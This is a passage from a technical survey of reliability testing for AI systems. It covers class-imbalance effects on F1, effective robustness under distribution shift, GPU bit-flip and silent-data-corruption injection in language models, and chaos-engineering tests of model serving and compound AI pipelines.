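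Since TPR and FPR don't depend on prevalence, a tester can measure them once and calculate F1 for any prevalence, without building a separate test set for each. Brabec and colleagues argue that resampling a test set to match real conditions can make the results less reliable. Suppose a factory has 400 defective and 600 good circuits for testing. Discarding defective circuits to reach 10% prevalence would leave only 67 of them and raise the standard error of the TPR from 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Having too few good circuits can be an even bigger problem. A classifier with an FPR of 0.1% would be expected to raise less than one false alarm on 600 good circuits, which is too few to estimate its precision when defects are rare.

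### When the fall in precision is real

With these corrections, a tester can tell whether the classifier has changed, but its users may care more about how many of its alarms are false. At 40% prevalence, the example classifier raises one false alarm for every six true ones. At 10%, half of its alarms are false, so a technician who re-measures each flagged circuit spends half the time on good circuits. At 1%, it would raise eleven false alarms for every true one, and its balanced accuracy would still be 0.90.

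Siblini and colleagues accept this point. They began with precision-based measures because false alarms waste human effort, and they suggest using calibrated scores alongside ordinary ones. If F1 falls but calibrated F1 doesn't, the cause is a change in prevalence, and adjusting the classifier's threshold for flagging a circuit may be enough. If both fall, the classifier has become worse at telling the classes apart and may need retraining. In credit-card fraud detection, where prevalence can change tenfold from one day to the next, it would be hard to tell from the ordinary score alone which had happened.

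The assumption that TPR stays constant can also fail. A process improvement may remove the obvious defects and leave the subtle ones, which would lower the TPR as well as the prevalence. Greater imbalance also raises the risk that tired inspectors will overlook defective parts, according to *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*. If inspectors check the classifier's alarms, the whole system can therefore miss more defects even when the classifier performs as well as before.

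### Imbalance in training and in service

So far, the classifier has been fixed and only the circuits it receives have changed. Imbalance in the training data is a separate hazard because it changes the classifier. The circuit-printing dataset has 95 real samples. If only 10% of them were defective, a network would have nine or ten examples of defects to learn from. Many networks trained on such data would do better overall by rarely flagging anything, which would lower the TPR itself. Balanced accuracy would then fall too, as it should when a classifier misses more defects.

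A classifier trained on data with 40% defective circuits builds that proportion into its probabilities, so they become too high when prevalence drops to 10%. The odds that a circuit is defective fall by a factor of six, from 0.40/0.60 to 0.10/0.90. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate before, a circuit to which it assigns a 50% chance of being defective now has a chance of about 14%. Dividing its predicted odds by six corrects this without retraining.

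To separate these effects, a tester can train one classifier on a set of circuits with 40% defective and another on an equally large set with 10% defective, then test both classifiers at each prevalence. The TPR and FPR show how the training imbalance affected the classifier, while the number of false alarms per true alarm shows what users would experience. Zeng and colleagues tested imbalance in service by varying the class proportions in the batches that already trained classifiers had to label.

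### Effective robustness

As with the degradation ratio for sensor faults, comparing models under any of these shifts raises the problem of how to allow for differences in clean performance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The second model is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but its accuracy has fallen by 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the first.

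They solve this by comparing each model with others of similar clean accuracy. For 78 ordinary classifiers, they plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on clean images, using a logarithmic scale that spreads out accuracies close to 100%, and fitted a trend line. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its clean accuracy. If the line predicts 0.70 for a clean accuracy of 0.80, and 0.80 for a clean accuracy of 0.90, the two models in the example have effective robustness of +5 and −4 percentage points.

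Most models in the study were close to the line, including many designed to be robust. On newly collected photographs, the main exceptions among the more accurate models had been trained on much more data, and even they gained only about one or two points. A model can also have high effective robustness but poor accuracy. Models trained against deliberately harmful input changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on similar video frames, but the ResNet50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. Taori and colleagues therefore look for gains in both effective robustness and accuracy under the shift.

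When models have different training data, the choice of clean test set can distort comparisons of their robustness. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on CIFAR-10 with models trained on ImageNet, another image collection. When CIFAR-10 was the only clean test, the ImageNet models had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on a shifted test set. When their accuracy was predicted from clean accuracy on both collections, this fell to 0.6 points. The ImageNet models had seemed robust largely because the clean test didn't match their training data, which made the predicted accuracy too low.

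Three classifiers are too few for a factory to fit a reliable trend line. But the circuit-printing pipeline has 128 possible configurations, and testing many of them with and without a shift would show whether the chosen ones perform better under the shift than their clean accuracy predicts.

### Synthetic and natural shift

A tester creates a synthetic shift by modifying existing data, for example by adding fog to photographs. A natural shift comes from data collected under different conditions, such as records from the week when a factory changed its ink. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that synthetic data give complete control, while real data are realistic but may contain unintended shifts. For example, the factory may also have had a new operator that week.

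Results on synthetic shifts don't reliably carry over to natural ones. Taori and colleagues found little or no transfer of robustness in many cases. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites similar evidence from WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets, where large performance drops remained even for methods that excelled on synthetic tasks.

More favourable evidence comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using 15 artificial corruptions as well as real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Average scores on the artificial corruptions correlated well with scores on the real photographs, at 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the match varied greatly between conditions:

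| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a realistic name is no guarantee of a realistic test.

The overall correlation of 0.76 is compatible with the earlier finding because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a model that is better at the task tends to score higher on both kinds of data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes this argument about language models, and removes the part of each score that ordinary performance predicts before comparing results across shifts. Without that step, a synthetic test may identify the model that does best in real snow but not show whether any technique made it more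 robust.

As with sensor noise, the severity of the shift matters. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of image classifiers can change between levels of the same corruption.

Synthetic corruptions can also stop being distribution shifts once they appear in the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on web images have already seen blur, noise and compression, so a good score on those corruptions may reflect familiarity. They designed six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Models with similar scores on the older corruptions differed widely on the new ones, and the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. A factory that trains its classifier on simulated shifts likewise has to test it on different ones, as Windmann and colleagues did with fault augmentation.

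## Injecting faults into the model and its computations

A classifier that receives correct readings from a familiar product can still mislabel circuits if something fails between its input and its output. Such faults range from a mistake in the preprocessing code to one wrong bit inside a chip.

### What can fail between input and output

Preprocessing often fails because two parts of the pipeline no longer match. Suppose engineers retrain the circuit classifier on standardized signals, but the fog nodes still subtract the old averages. Every reading then reaches the network with a constant offset, as if all the sensors had drifted at once. A tester can inject this fault by changing a few stored numbers.

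Faulty hardware can also corrupt preprocessing. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs (the chips that run most large neural networks) from ByteDance's data centres. In one case, a GPU miscalculated the index numbers a language model uses to look up each piece of text in a table. An index pointed outside the table, and the program crashed a few lines later, in code that had no errors.

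A model can also get stuck giving the same answer for every input. If 10% of circuits are defective, a classifier that passes every circuit is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Zeng and colleagues included a simulated pipeline failure among the hazards in their circuit-printing experiment.

Another hazard is NaN ("not a number"), a special value produced by undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. Almost any later calculation that uses a NaN also gives NaN, and testing whether NaN is greater or less than another number always returns "false". If every defect probability became NaN, a program that rejects circuits with a probability above 0.5 would pass them all, while one that accepts circuits with a probability below 0.5 would reject them all, and either program might not report an error.

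Many hardware errors begin as a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A particle strike or voltage fluctuation can flip a bit once, which engineers call a soft error. A worn or badly made chip can miscalculate repeatedly. When the hardware does not report an error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective chips, because many fail only on particular data. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year in service.

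### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in a binary form of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (a power of two) and 23 hold the fraction. These are the effects of flipping different bits of the number 0.5:

| Flipped bit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sign (bit 31) | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (bit 30) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
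| Last exponent bit (bit 23) | 1 |
| First fraction bit (bit 22) | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit (bit 0) | 0.50000006 |

The exponent of 0.5 is −1. The computer adds 127 to the exponent and stores the result, 126, as 01111110. Flipping the first bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the exponent becomes 127 and the number becomes 2¹²⁷.

The same flip can also shrink a number. The number 3 has a 1 in the top exponent bit, and flipping it to 0 leaves about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which is practically zero. But most weights in a neural network lie between −2 and 2, where that bit is always 0, so the flip usually makes them enormous or invalid.

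Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced one soft error through a language model in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. An injected bit flip changed an intermediate result from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷, and later calculations spread the error until the output changed.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. Language models often use 16-bit formats to save memory. The bfloat16 format keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven fraction bits, while float16 has five exponent bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16, but only into 32,768 in float16. A random flip hits an exponent bit 50% of the time in bfloat16, 31% in float16 and 25% in the 32-bit format.

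Huang, Di and Li (2026) found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that language models recovered best from bit flips in integers, followed by float16, the 32-bit format and bfloat16. Integers have no exponent, so flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps.

### Running an injection experiment

The tester first chooses where to inject the fault. The easiest method is to overwrite a weight or an intermediate result in the model's own software, but this cannot reproduce many of the crashes that real hardware errors cause. Chai and colleagues instead flipped bits in the GPU's registers, the small stores that hold each instruction's values. Some registers contain memory addresses, and a wrong address can crash the program. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is more realistic, but can be orders of magnitude slower.

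The tester next chooses the error pattern, such as one random bit flip, several flips or a value replaced by zero, and when to inject the error. A flip in a weight affects every later calculation that uses the weight until someone reloads the model, while a flip in an intermediate result directly affects only one calculation.

The tester also needs a matched clean run, as in the sensor experiments. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so Huang and colleagues set theirs to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) gave the clean and faulty training runs the same random seed and data order. When no fault was injected, the two runs produced identical weights.

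Even the other requests that a server processes at the same time can change a model's answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, found that, with no fault present, regrouping the requests changed 11% of a model's answers to programming problems, while a bit flip changed 13%. If the clean and faulty runs had grouped requests differently, the researchers could have wrongly attributed many of the changes to the bit flip.

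Finally, the tester compares the two outputs and classifies the result:

| Result | Circuit classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masked | The label stays the same | The answer stays the same |
| Silently wrong | A defective circuit passes | The answer is fluent but wrong |
| Visibly broken | The defect probability is NaN | The answer is gibberish |
| Crashed | No label arrives | The program stops |

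A fault can change a language model's answer without making it wrong, so tests of these models need one more category of outcome. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in stored intermediate results and checked the answers that had been correct before. Of the answers that changed, 2.3% became wrong on programming problems, compared with 59% on trivia questions. Most of the answers that became wrong were to questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. Such questions made up 11% of the trivia tests but accounted for all the trivia answers that became wrong. The wrong answers also looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so a person reading them would have little reason to suspect the hardware.

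Chai and colleagues tested six small language models, with 4,000 runs for each. On average, one bit flip changed the output or crashed the program in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. The flips seem to have acted almost independently, because eight independent flips would be expected to change the output or crash the program in 85.9% of runs. These figures overstate the number of wrong answers, since the study counts any changed token as silent corruption.

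Crashes increased much faster than silent errors as the number of flips rose. A crash ends the run before a wrong answer can appear, as a blackout did for the power-grid agent, so the tester should report both the crash rate and the silent error rate.

The position of the flipped bit affected silent errors far more than crashes. Flipping bit 30 silently changed the output in up to about 24% of runs, while flipping the lowest bits did so in fewer than 1%. Low-bit flips still crashed the program in about 17% of runs, perhaps because a small change that is harmless in a weight can be harmful in a memory address.

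### The parameter vulnerability factor

Protecting every part of a model against bit flips is expensive, so engineers want to know which parts need it most. *PVF* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this with the parameter vulnerability factor, the probability that corrupting a given parameter or group of parameters makes the model's output wrong.

To estimate it, the tester flips a random bit in the chosen part of a trained model, runs the model on a test input and checks the output against the right answer. After repeating this N times with different flips and inputs, the tester counts the D cases in which a correct output became wrong:

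PVF = D / N

The researchers calculated the factor for a model that predicts which content a user will click on, using a million injections for each value. The model has embedding tables, which turn categories into lists of numbers. A "bottom" network processes the other inputs, and a "top" network combines both results into a prediction.

| Part of the model | One flip | 128 flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
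| Top network | 0.4% | 40% |
| Bottom network | Lower than the top network | 10% |
| Embedding tables | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% |

The tables are resilient because each prediction reads only a few of their rows, so a flip in any other row has no effect. The top network is the most vulnerable, probably because few calculations come after it to dampen an error.

These figures apply once a flip has occurred in the part being tested. Larger parts take up more memory, so they have more flips. The embedding tables have about 540 million parameters and the top network has 320,001, so random flips would hit the tables about 1,700 times as often. Even if the tables' factor were as high as 0.0001%, 1,700 flips would cause about 0.0017 wrong outputs on average, compared with 0.004 from one flip in the top network. The top network would still be the greater risk, but by a much smaller margin than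 in the original percentages.

Meta, where Jiao and colleagues worked, suggests storing the most vulnerable parameters on the best-protected hardware. They say the factor guided decisions about handling errors in the company's own AI chip.

### How errors spread through a language model

Huang and colleagues built LLMFI, a tool that can inject a fault at any stage of a language model's computation. The model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for reuse. It then generates the first token of its answer, followed by the others one at a time.

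The researchers tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks. They injected one flip per run and repeated each question ten times with the flip in different places. A "computation fault" corrupted an intermediate result, and a "memory fault" corrupted a weight. The table gives the models' average accuracy, in percent, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and programming problems (HumanEval).

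| When the flip occurred | Yes-or-no, computation | Yes-or-no, memory | Programming, computation | Programming, memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flip | 83.71 | 83.71 | 42.43 | 42.43 |
| While reading the prompt | 82.81 | 82.05 | 40.18 | 38.23 |
| At the first token | 79.47 | 83.12 | 38.48 | 37.43 |
| At a later token | 83.71 | 83.71 | 41.99 | 41.85 |

On the yes-or-no questions, a computation fault at the first token lowered the score by 4.2 points. Later faults didn't affect the score because the first token already contains the answer. This result therefore doesn't show that later faults are harmless in tasks with longer answers.

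On the programming problems, memory faults during prompt reading did more damage than computation faults, possibly because a program needs many tokens and a corrupted weight can affect all of them. The test has only 164 problems, so differences of about one point could be due to chance.

The harm also depends on which bit is flipped, which an average over random flips doesn't show. Flipping only the top exponent bit while one model, Phi, read yes-or-no questions lowered its accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, but most other flips did little harm.

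A second flip in the same weight more than doubled the drop in Phi's average score over the 13 tasks, from 1.6 to 3.6 points. Phi scored 65.5 without faults, 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two.

The last three or four of a model's roughly 30 blocks of layers were the most sensitive to computation faults at the first token. On a set of science questions, faults in Phi's last three blocks left accuracy slightly above 80%, compared with 81–82% for faults in the earlier blocks. Huang and colleagues think the later blocks correct many errors from the earlier ones, but few blocks remain to correct errors near the output. Chai and colleagues likewise found that the output layer was the most vulnerable component in all six of their models.

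The two studies disagree about the early layers. Chai and colleagues measured an error rate of nearly 30% for faults in the first layer of one model, Llama 3.2-3B. The studies used different models and injected faults differently, but their scoring may also explain part of the disagreement. Chai and colleagues count an early fault as an error if it changes the wording of a correct answer, while such a fault does not lower accuracy in the study by Huang and colleagues.

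### What defective chips do

Most of these experiments flip one bit at a time, which imitates many soft errors reasonably well. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined permanent defects instead. They simulated the logic gates of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU and forced single points in its circuits to stay at 0 or 1. The simulated chip then ran 63 small programs, mostly additions, multiplications and matrix calculations. The work took more than three million simulator hours.

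About 25,000 of the simulated runs ended in silent corruption, with some 600 million wrong values between them:

| Type of wrong value | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Replaced by zero | 50.68% |
| Valid number with one or more flipped bits | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the values with flipped bits, and therefore less than a fifth of all wrong values. Some of the zeros may reflect the design of the test, because the output memory held zeros at the start and a defect that stopped a calculation left them in place. In a program that reuses its memory, the same defect might leave old results behind, which would be harder to notice.

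A monitor that checks only for invalid numbers would have missed about 99% of the wrong values. It might still catch more than 1% of the incidents, since one defect can produce many wrong values and a single NaN among them would trigger an alert.

Single-flip experiments may exaggerate some effects of defective chips and understate others. In the simulated chip, exponent bits flipped less often than fraction bits, so choosing bits at random produces too many very large errors. But one defect often corrupted many values at once. Faults in the control circuits commonly corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the GPU's processing units, far more than a single flip in one weight does.

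Tests with single flips could therefore overstate or understate the accuracy loss on a defective chip. The ranking of a model's parts could also change, because these defects seldom flipped the bit that did the most damage in the other studies. This matters in practice because Zheng and colleagues traced most of ByteDance's silent corruption to defective GPUs.

Tung and colleagues recommend injecting zeros, invalid numbers and flips in the proportions measured for each part of the chip. They also found that wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, so scattering errors at random would be unrealistic. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) applies a similar approach to training, simulating thousands of faults with a model of permanent GPU defects.

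### Planners and controllers

Many robots and game-playing agents use two models. A planner, usually a language model, divides a task into steps, and a smaller controller chooses each movement. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied how well each model tolerates the errors that occur when engineers lower a chip's voltage to save battery power.

The researchers mainly tested an agent that gathers materials and makes tools in the video game Minecraft. They flipped random bits in the results of its calculations and repeated each trial at least 100 times. They measured the severity of the faults by the bit error rate, the share of bits that flip.

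The agent's success rate fell sharply when the planner's error rate reached about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one bit in 50 million. The controller tolerated an error rate about 5,000 times higher, about 1 × 10⁻⁴ or one bit in 10,000, before success dropped notably.

Part of this gap comes from the planner's size. It does about 50 times as much arithmetic per call, so it has many more errors at the same error rate. Accounting for this still leaves a gap of roughly 100-fold.

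Xie and colleagues give several other reasons. The agent rarely consults its planner, so one bad instruction can send it in the wrong direction for hundreds of steps. The agent calls the controller at every step, so the next decision can correct a bad movement, and several different movements would often work.

The planner's internal numbers also include a few that are much larger than the rest. The model repeatedly rescales its numbers using their average and spread, so one large error can distort the rescaling of every number. In one example, an error raised the planner's average from 5.36 to 9.93, while an error in the controller raised the controller's spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

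The controller's tolerance for errors also depended on what the agent was doing. Errors did little harm while the agent searched for trees, but they could ruin the precise series of blows needed to chop one down. Performance degraded more gradually on tasks involving animals, where events are less predictable, than on chopping wood or mining stone. A tester who injected errors only while the agent was exploring would overestimate its resilience.

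### When the damage outlasts the error

Errors during training can have lasting effects because the model learns from its corrupted calculations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults while training two small language models. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 intermediate values, then let training continue for a total of about 800 steps in one model and 950 in the other. They compared the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, with the loss at the same step of a run without faults.

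For each kind of fault, they recorded the largest difference in loss and the final difference. Because clean runs also vary, they divided each result by the largest difference they had seen between two clean runs.

A language model uses numbers called queries and keys to decide which earlier words to pay attention to, and numbers called values to carry information from those words. Faults in the values caused the largest jumps in loss, but these faded as training continued, while faults in the queries and keys barely disturbed the loss at first and left the largest differences at the end of training.

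The pattern held when the researchers injected faults a tenth as often, in a different layer, or in only 1% of the values. A tester who ranked these faults by the jump in loss would protect the wrong calculations, and an alarm triggered by such jumps could miss the most harmful faults.

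## Injecting failures of computers, networks and external services

An AI system can fail even when its inputs are correct and its model is intact. A server may crash, a message may arrive late, or a search engine that an agent relies on may return an outdated page. Chaos engineering is the practice of injecting such faults into a live service. *ReliabilityBench* traces it to tools that Netflix used to break parts of its own systems on purpose.

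### Intercepting what passes between components

The tester usually places a small program, called a proxy, between two components. Every message passes through the proxy, which can delay it, drop it, alter it or cut the connection. The components run unchanged. Iannillo and colleagues put a proxy between language-model agents and their tools. For each call, the proxy reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, changes the call or its result if so, and logs what it did.

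The same method works on robots. Many of them run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes an injector that intercepts messages on a channel carrying camera or lidar (laser range-finder) data and corrupts, delays or drops them.

Test results depend on the level at which the tester injects a fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) studied teams of language-model agents that send each other messages over a network. The researchers injected faults into the network's lower levels, such as lost or damaged packets, in 3,600 runs, and in 36% of these the agents experienced none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept damaged text, probably because network software checks packets and resends bad ones. To find out how agents respond to a garbled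 message, a tester therefore has to garble it after the network software has delivered it.

Some planned faults never reach their target, for example when an agent calls no tools. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults in their main experiment but excluded 318 from the analysis because they never received the planned fault.

An experiment on a live service needs a limit on the damage and a way to stop. For example, a tester could send 1% of requests through the proxy and set it to switch off if more than 5% of those requests fail. Tests on an isolated copy need limits too, since an agent could wait forever for a tool that never responds. Iannillo and colleagues limited every run to 3,000 seconds. Their proxy injects no faults by default, and it labels the responses it has altered so that engineers can tell injected faults from real ones.

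### What to measure

Accuracy misses much of the damage at this layer, so testers add measures of service:

| Measure | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Completion rate | Share of requests or tasks that finish |
| 99th-percentile delay | The delay that 99% of requests do not exceed |
| Share of requests affected ("blast radius") | Share of the requests in progress that the fault harms |
| Components reached ("cascade depth") | Number of components to which the failure spreads |
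| Time to detection | From the start of the fault to the first alarm |
| Time to repair | From the alarm to normal service |

The slowest percentiles show delays that an average hides. If 980 requests take one second and 20 take a minute, the average is 2.2 seconds and the 99th percentile is 60 seconds. A request that never finishes has no recorded delay, so a system that drops its slowest requests can appear to speed up. Reports should therefore give the completion rate alongside the delays.

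Many papers report a "mean time to recovery", which may or may not include the time taken to detect the failure. Detection can take a large part of the total. *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems* (2026) describes small wireless devices that each run part of a neural network and regularly send "heartbeat" messages to a server. When a device fails, the server gives its part of the network to another device. If heartbeats came every ten seconds and the server waited for three to go missing, it would take 20 to 30 seconds to notice a crash. A shorter interval would speed up detection but use more battery power.

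### Losing a computer

A single copy of a large language model often runs across several GPUs, so one fault can disable all of them. *LUMEN* (2026) notes that a crashed machine takes down all its GPUs at once. A network fault has a similar effect when messages between machines become so slow that the service has to treat a working machine as lost.

Such failures are routine. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18 weeks of records from a cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 running copies of various models. Copies restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day, and the median restart took 3.5 minutes. In at least 77% of cases, the software had failed but the GPUs appeared intact.

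The researchers then ran two copies of one language model under a load that two could handle but one could not, and killed one copy. Restarting it took 148 seconds. Meanwhile, the median wait for the first token of an answer rose from 1.3 seconds to about 20 seconds, and six requests failed.

A shortage of memory caused most of the delay. The surviving copy had room for the intermediate results of about 55 requests. That space filled roughly 110 seconds after the crash, and new requests then had to queue. A restart in less than 110 seconds would probably have avoided most of the waiting. When the researchers kept a standby engine ready on the same GPUs, it took over in 5.8 seconds, waits rose only briefly and one request failed. The standby engine reduced the memory available for requests by 9%.

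The effect of a crash also depends on load. At half the request rate, one copy could have served everyone, and users might hardly have noticed the crash. A result for node loss therefore means little unless the tester reports how busy the system was.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow*, split a smaller model across groups of four machines. Normally, when one machine fails, the other three in its group sit idle. Their software, KevlarFlow, keeps those three working by sharing the matching machine from another group. In their tests, it reduced the average wait for the first token by a factor of up to 379 and the average time to complete an answer by a factor of up to 3.1. The 379-fold reduction occurred at a load that KevlarFlow could handle after the failure but the ordinary system could not.

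Qian and colleagues also report that recovery took about 30 seconds instead of ten minutes, making it 20 times faster. They measured the 30 seconds themselves but took the ten minutes from another paper. Compared with the 3.5-minute median in the production cluster, recovery would be about seven times faster, although the models and hardware differ.

Both experiments injected each failure at a chosen moment. *GhostServe* (2026) instead injects failures at random points while requests are running, with failure rates between 5% and 15%. Timing matters because a crash near the end of a long answer can waste more work than one near the start.

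Small devices outside data centres often have no spares. *SlimEdge* (2025) spreads a neural network over 12 devices. With four of them offline, the other eight met an accuracy target of 82.65%, compared with 86.33% when all 12 were working. They met it after the software had redistributed the work, so the result doesn't show performance at the moment of failure.

*Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a small computer that predicts temperatures for refrigerated goods and had outages lasting from 1.5 to 48.7 hours. A dead sensor battery stopped predictions for 16.9 hours and a broken power cable for 12, until someone replaced the part. A laboratory test in which a script restarts the failed part within seconds would leave out most of this repair time. The system kept working when its internet connection failed, because the model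 ran locally. But each prediction started only when a reading arrived from one supplementary sensor, so losing that sensor would stop the system even if the main sensor still worked.

### When a correct answer arrives too late

In a control loop, a computer measures something, adjusts it and measures again. Late data can make such a loop fail even if every value is correct.

Suppose a drone is hovering 10 cm too high. Ten times a second, its controller reads the height and orders a move that cancels the whole error. The table shows the drone's error in centimetres at each step:

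| Step | Fresh readings | 0.1 seconds late | 0.2 seconds late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

With fresh readings, the drone reaches the right height in one step. When readings are 0.1 seconds late, the controller sends a second descent command before it receives the result of the first, and the drone bobs up and down indefinitely. At 0.2 seconds, the swings keep growing. A test that checked only the values would miss this problem, because every reading was accurate when the sensor took it and every command was right for the reading the controller had.

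A controller that corrected half the error at a time would settle even with readings 0.2 seconds late, but it would respond more slowly to a gust of wind. The acceptable delay therefore depends on the controller. Testers can set a deadline for each message and count any later answer as a failure, even if it is correct. At ten readings a second, a message from the slowest 1% occurs about once every ten seconds, so the 99th percentile of delay matters more than the average.

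The effect also depends on which message is late. A delayed battery reading would hardly matter to the drone. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes tests of a self-driving racing car's software in which testers can set a separate delay for each message channel.

Losing a message on a network often only delays it, because the sender resends any message the receiver hasn't acknowledged. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) models this process in the messaging software many robots use. Across 270 test scenarios, the model's delay predictions had a mean error of 1.8%. The paper recommends keeping each message small enough to fit in one packet, or at most about five, because the receiver needs every piece. If a network loses 5% of packets, a one-packet message arrives intact at the first attempt 95% of the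 time, but a 20-packet camera image only 36% of the time. The model leaves out congestion, so delays on a busy network could be longer than it predicts.

Resending lost data does not always help. A drone's controller may do better to skip a lost height reading than to wait for it to be resent, since a newer reading will arrive a tenth of a second later.

### 150 incidents and a six-component testbed

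Language-model agents depend on search indexes, databases and other services, and failures often arise at the connections between them. *Compound AI System Reliability* describes a question-answering system in which rebuilding the search index changed how it scored documents. Afterwards, 40% of the documents it retrieved were irrelevant, but the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The system's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59. Every component still passed its health checks, and nobody noticed the problem for eleven days.

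The researchers collected 150 incident reports, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the incidents into 23 kinds of failure in five groups:

| Group | Incidents | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers based on poor documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow service delays everything else |
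| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data change type between components |

A slow tool can slow the whole system. The orchestrator, the program that coordinates the components, keeps each request open while it waits for the tool, and open requests use memory that other requests need. In eight of ten such incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. Retries can also run up large bills, as when one program kept repeating a request that could not succeed and incurred $2,400 in charges over a weekend.

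Silent failures made up 51% of the incidents. Engineers took an average of 12 minutes to detect crashes but 4.2 days to detect silent failures, about 500 times as long. Like the bug reports described earlier, these records leave out failures that nobody noticed, so the true gap is probably larger.

The researchers then built a testbed with six components: a router for incoming questions, a document retriever, a program that ranks the documents, a language model, a program that runs four tools, and an orchestrator. They designed one fault scenario for each of the 23 kinds of failure. In one, they replaced the model that encodes documents for search, and in another, they added 200-millisecond delays to imitate a slow service. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each protection, and measured how many components the failure reached, the share of requests affected, the time to detection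 and the time to recovery.

| Protection | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a component after five failures in 30 seconds | Components reached fell from 3.8 to 0.4 |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and connections | Requests affected fell from 78% to 28% |
| Quality gate | Checks relevance and factual consistency between steps | Caught 73% of silent degradation |
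| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense | Caught 81% of errors in well-formed outputs |
| Typed interface | Rejects data of the wrong type | Integration failures fell by 92% |

Systems with at least three of these protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with basic monitoring. Most companies would see a smaller benefit, because many already retry failed requests after increasingly long pauses, which the baseline did not do. The results are averages for each protection, so they do not show which of the 23 faults did the most damage.

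Both recovery times are much shorter than the 4.2 days that real silent failures went unnoticed, so either the testbed didn't reproduce such long detection delays or its recovery times exclude them.

The testbed's simple quality gate could have stopped one of the real failures, in which a company's retrieval system began to encode documents and questions with different models. The average similarity between a question and the retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the company learned of the problem nine days later from a user's complaint. The gate blocks any average below 0.62, though the right threshold will differ between systems. The testbed's gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request.

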